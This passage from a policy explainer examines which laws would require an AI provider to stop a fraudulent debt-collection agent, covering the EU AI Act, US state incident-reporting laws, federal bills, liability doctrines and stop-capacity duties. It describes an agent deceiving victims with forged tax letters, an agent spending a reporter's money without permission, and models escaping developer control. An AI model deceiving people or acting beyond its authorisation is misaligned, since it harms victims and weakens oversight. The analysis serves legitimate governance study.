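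The result may be different for files, which some providers store for operators so that agents can consult them later. If the fake debt collector has uploaded its forged tax letter, the provider is probably hosting it. The complaint from Munich might then give the provider knowledge on 8 March, since the forgery is clearly illegal, and the provider would have to delete the file promptly to keep its immunity. But deleting it would achieve little, because the operator could paste the same letter into its next request. Victims also can't give the exact location of a file in somebody else's private account.

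If the agent advertised on a social network, the network would clearly be a host and would have to deal with a valid notice about the advertisements. Article 18 wouldn't apply to either company unless the scam put somebody in danger, for example through threats of violence against people who refused to pay.

### A 48-hour deadline

The US Take It Down Act sets a fixed deadline for removing images instead of requiring platforms to act "promptly". Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as signed into law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent. It gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process. After a valid request from the person in the image, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces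 the removal requirements.

The deadline runs from when the request arrives, so the platform gains nothing by leaving it unread. The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content and those that regularly publish such images. An API provider is normally neither, and the tax scam does not involve intimate images, so the Act requires nothing of the provider in the example.

If Congress copied the deadline for complaints about agents, the provider would have to act by 10 March. That would spare the 200 people who paid from 11 March, who together would keep $400,000. A deadline counted from the second complaint would spare 160 people.

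However, a fraudulent debt collector is harder to recognise than an intimate image. Honest debt collectors also send unwelcome emails, and people who owe money complain about them. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object. Applying the same rules to API accounts would invite the false complaints from competitors that Judge Smith feared in *Perfect 10 v. Visa*. A safer rule would give the provider 48 hours to investigate and, if the complaint looked credible, have it stop the agent from asking anyone for money until the investigation ended.

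### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties begin before anyone complains. Companies that sell general-purpose models must document them and tell firms that build on them what the models can and can't do. The Act is stricter about models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train has such risk. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to break their safeguards. They must also reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

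Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act contains little on malicious misuse of agents. The voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act includes much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse. But the code concentrates on very large harms: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. A provider could work to prevent all of these without ever looking for a scam with 300 victims.

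Most of the Act's other rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for courts or school admissions. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A debt-collection agent probably isn't high-risk, so the requirement that people be able to stop high-risk systems wouldn't apply to it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

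In the example, most of the Act's burden falls on the operator, which must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The scam may also break the Act's ban on AI systems that deliberately deceive people into decisions that cause them significant harm. Breaking that ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Act is unlikely to do much to deter a firm that forges letters from the tax office.

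The provider's main duty would be to report. Serious incidents include serious harm to property, and the code of practice gives the provider 15 days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in such harm. If the complaint of 8 March was enough to tell the provider this, the report would be due on 23 March. It isn't clear that lost savings count as harm to property, though. The report would go to a regulator that supervises models, not one that investigates debt collectors, and the agent could keep running in the meantime.

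Gardhouse and colleagues have a more basic objection. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company in the chain has a clear role. Both assumptions are less reliable for agents. When Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Testing the model before release could hardly have predicted the fish order. When several companies are involved in an agent, each can also have too little information to meet its own duties.

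The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims in the EU to sue over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A separate directive makes companies strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so the victim in Munich couldn't use it to recover $2,000.

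### Incident reports in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets the ordinary reporting deadline at 72 hours.

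The 24-hour rule probably wouldn't have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It applies only to critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A user's plan to shoot people at a school falls outside the definition unless the plan is exceptionally large and the model contributes to it.

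California's list of catastrophic risks includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would count as theft by false pretences if a person did it. The July text of a federal bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses nearly the same words. The tax scam still wouldn't qualify in California, because the operator is directing it and $600,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold.

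California also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Since every agent is a model combined with other software, a provider has an obvious argument for this exclusion even in a much larger case.

So neither state's law would have required the provider to act on the two complaints. Perez points out that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to stop a system. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The three states' laws cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The federal draft discussed in that article would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

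### Bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals below is law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, text released 2 December | Government testing, power to block models, developer liability |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Approval before a model's release |
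| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; sponsor has since revised it | Independent evaluation, power to block models |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft from June | Broad AI law, including rules for frontier models |
| CLAIM Act | House draft from October | Easier suits against AI developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 | Product liability for AI |
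| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft from March | Duty of care for developers and deployers |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Draft reported in September | Duty of care, power to block models |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the SAFE AI Act as the toughest of the recent bills. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed too dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises incident reporting, civil penalties and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules. The text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

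The bill's most relevant rule for the fraud makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Whether the victims could use it may depend on whose intention counts, because the operator intended the agent to lie but the model provider didn't. The rule could cover the scam if it excludes only actions the developer intended. If it excludes actions that any user intended, it would not cover the scam, though it would cover an honest debt collector's agent that invented tax debts on its own. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

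Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act deal mainly with whether a model is safe enough to release, a decision made long before anyone knows about a particular operator. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports. It carried over one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the Republican co-sponsor hasn't formally joined the revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

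A confidential draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers is narrower still. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Ordinary fraud would not qualify, no matter how many complaints arrived.

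Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation in October. A few senators from both parties want to go further and make the makers and users of advanced models criminally liable for misuse of those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

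The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI developers. Under the Senate bill's text on congress.wiki, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that both individuals and state attorneys general could sue.

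In the example, the victims might propose a model that refuses to claim to represent a tax office. The complaints of 8 and 12 March would matter only if each new API request counted as a new distribution, because otherwise they came too late to affect the design. The provider would have no duty to answer them.

A general duty of care handles complaints more naturally. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Two independent complaints had made further losses easy to foresee by 12 March at the latest. The provider would have to take reasonable steps, but a court would decide afterwards which steps were reasonable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later draft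 by Senate negotiators that also includes a duty of care and would override state AI laws.

### Changing negligence law without a statute

Judges could make similar changes themselves. The 300 victims' losses would be purely financial, which is a gap in negligence law. Ramakrishnan proposes narrowing this gap by giving developers a duty of care when a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Lying to strangers to get their money is a good example of such behaviour. The proposal would fit less well if the operator wrote the false story and the model only translated it into German.

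He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help plaintiffs who can see the agent's emails but not the provider's training records or logs.

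Both proposals would give the victims a case even if nobody had complained, and the complaints would make it stronger. The provider could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, for instance by reading complaints about fraud within a day or two. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve this. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly. His malfunction doctrine might ease the problem a little, because plaintiffs wouldn't need the provider's internal research to make their case.

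Other scholars, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability for some harms from advanced AI. Under strict liability, the provider in the example would owe the full $600,000, including the losses before 8 March. This would give it an incentive to look, as Shavell described. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. A provider that paid for every harm but received only part of the benefits might withdraw useful services.

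Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, addresses a different defence, that the developer couldn't have foreseen an accident because the agent caused it in a strange way. His example is a home agent that starts a fire by turning on a stove at night. He wants courts to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. They would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury.

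Abungu argues that agents are hard to predict partly because developers chose performance over predictability, so developers shouldn't be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse. This argument is more convincing for the fire than for the fraud. In the fraud example, the provider can hardly call the losses after 12 March unforeseeable, and the danger comes from the operator rather than the model's obscurity. Abungu also limits his proposal to personal injury, so a court that fully adopted it still wouldn't have to help people who had lost only money.

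Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares liability with two alternatives. A government could give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure, or it could compensate victims regardless of fault. He cites an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, a loss far too small to justify a lawsuit.

A compensation fund would suit the 300 victims too, since few would hire a lawyer over $2,000. They could claim in March and wouldn't have to prove what the provider knew. But the provider would have no more reason to stop the agent than before, unless its payments into the fund rose with the number of claims against its customers. Immunity could be worse for the victims, because a provider might pass its annual audit and still ignore two emails about one operator. Making the immunity depend on how the provider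 handles complaints would bring back part of the knowledge-and-ability rule.

### A duty to be able to stop

Perez would start with the ability to intervene. He examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they should preserve or when the system could restart. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026 but hasn't become law. Perez thinks the name is misleading because a switch does little good until the law settles who may use it and on what evidence.

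He proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where somebody could halt it. In an emergency, regulators could also order the companies that supply the infrastructure to stop an agent. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to see the evidence. He also proposes fallback arrangements in case any of these measures fail.

In the tax scam example, the provider would have to prepare before 1 March. It would need a way to suspend this operator without disrupting others, a record linking the agent's requests to an account, and an employee with authority to act. The operator would need its own way to stop the agent from sending emails. A regulator who saw the complaints could then order the emails stopped if both companies refused to act.

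Perez's duty would have made a quick stop possible on 8 March, but wouldn't by itself have made the provider carry one out. The duty therefore works better alongside a deadline for complaints than as a replacement for one. Its main advantage is that an inspector can test compliance in advance by asking a provider to suspend a dummy account and timing how long that takes.

### Checking customers before they start

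A law could also require providers to check who their operators are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it hadn't finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposal applied more to rented computing power than to API access. Some providers have introduced their own checks. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government identity document before giving organisations API access to some of its most advanced models.

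A provider that checks its customers can also sell different capabilities to different people. Perez recounts that in June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group that included cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The public version, Claude Fable 5, was the same model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A provider could do something similar for agents that ask strangers for money, offering a basic account for ordinary use and checking debt collectors more closely.

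Before 1 March, the provider would then have asked the fake debt collector for its registration, its owners' names and a description of the agent. A determined fraudster would lie or buy access through a reseller, but checking a registration number is much easier than checking a million emails, and a real name would give the police somebody to look for. The checks would also burden honest operators. A student testing an agent over a weekend shouldn't need as much paperwork as a bank, so the checks would have to depend on what the agent can do and how many people it can reach.

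### When a duty on one company lets another relax

Legislators often put safety duties on the company closest to the harm, because it knows most about how people use the product. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* explains how this can backfire. Its author worked with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari on a game-theoretic model of two companies. One makes a general-purpose AI model, the other builds a product on it, and each decides how much to spend on safety and performance. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

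To illustrate their result with made-up numbers, suppose that without regulation the model provider contributes 6 units of safety to a product and the operator contributes 4, for a total of 10. The provider doesn't cut back, because the operator wouldn't make up the difference and a less safe product would sell badly. Then a law requires the operator to bring the product's total up to 8. The provider can now reduce its contribution to 2, because the operator must supply the other 6. The operator complies with the law and contributes more than before, but the product's total safety falls from 10 to 8.

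Kleinberg, Heidari and their co-author found that this can happen when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. Well-chosen requirements for both companies can prevent it, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. In some versions of the model, both companies also ended up better off. The model doesn't measure the effect of any actual law or show whether fines, audits or lawsuits would work best.

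It also describes companies that both want to sell a good product, so it fits an honest debt collector better than the fraudster. An honest firm would respond to a duty by testing its agent, and the provider might then test less. The fraudster would do nothing for safety whatever the law required, so any safety would have to come from the provider. A law that put duties only on operators would therefore protect the 300 victims least, and it could also weaken the provider's checks on everybody else.
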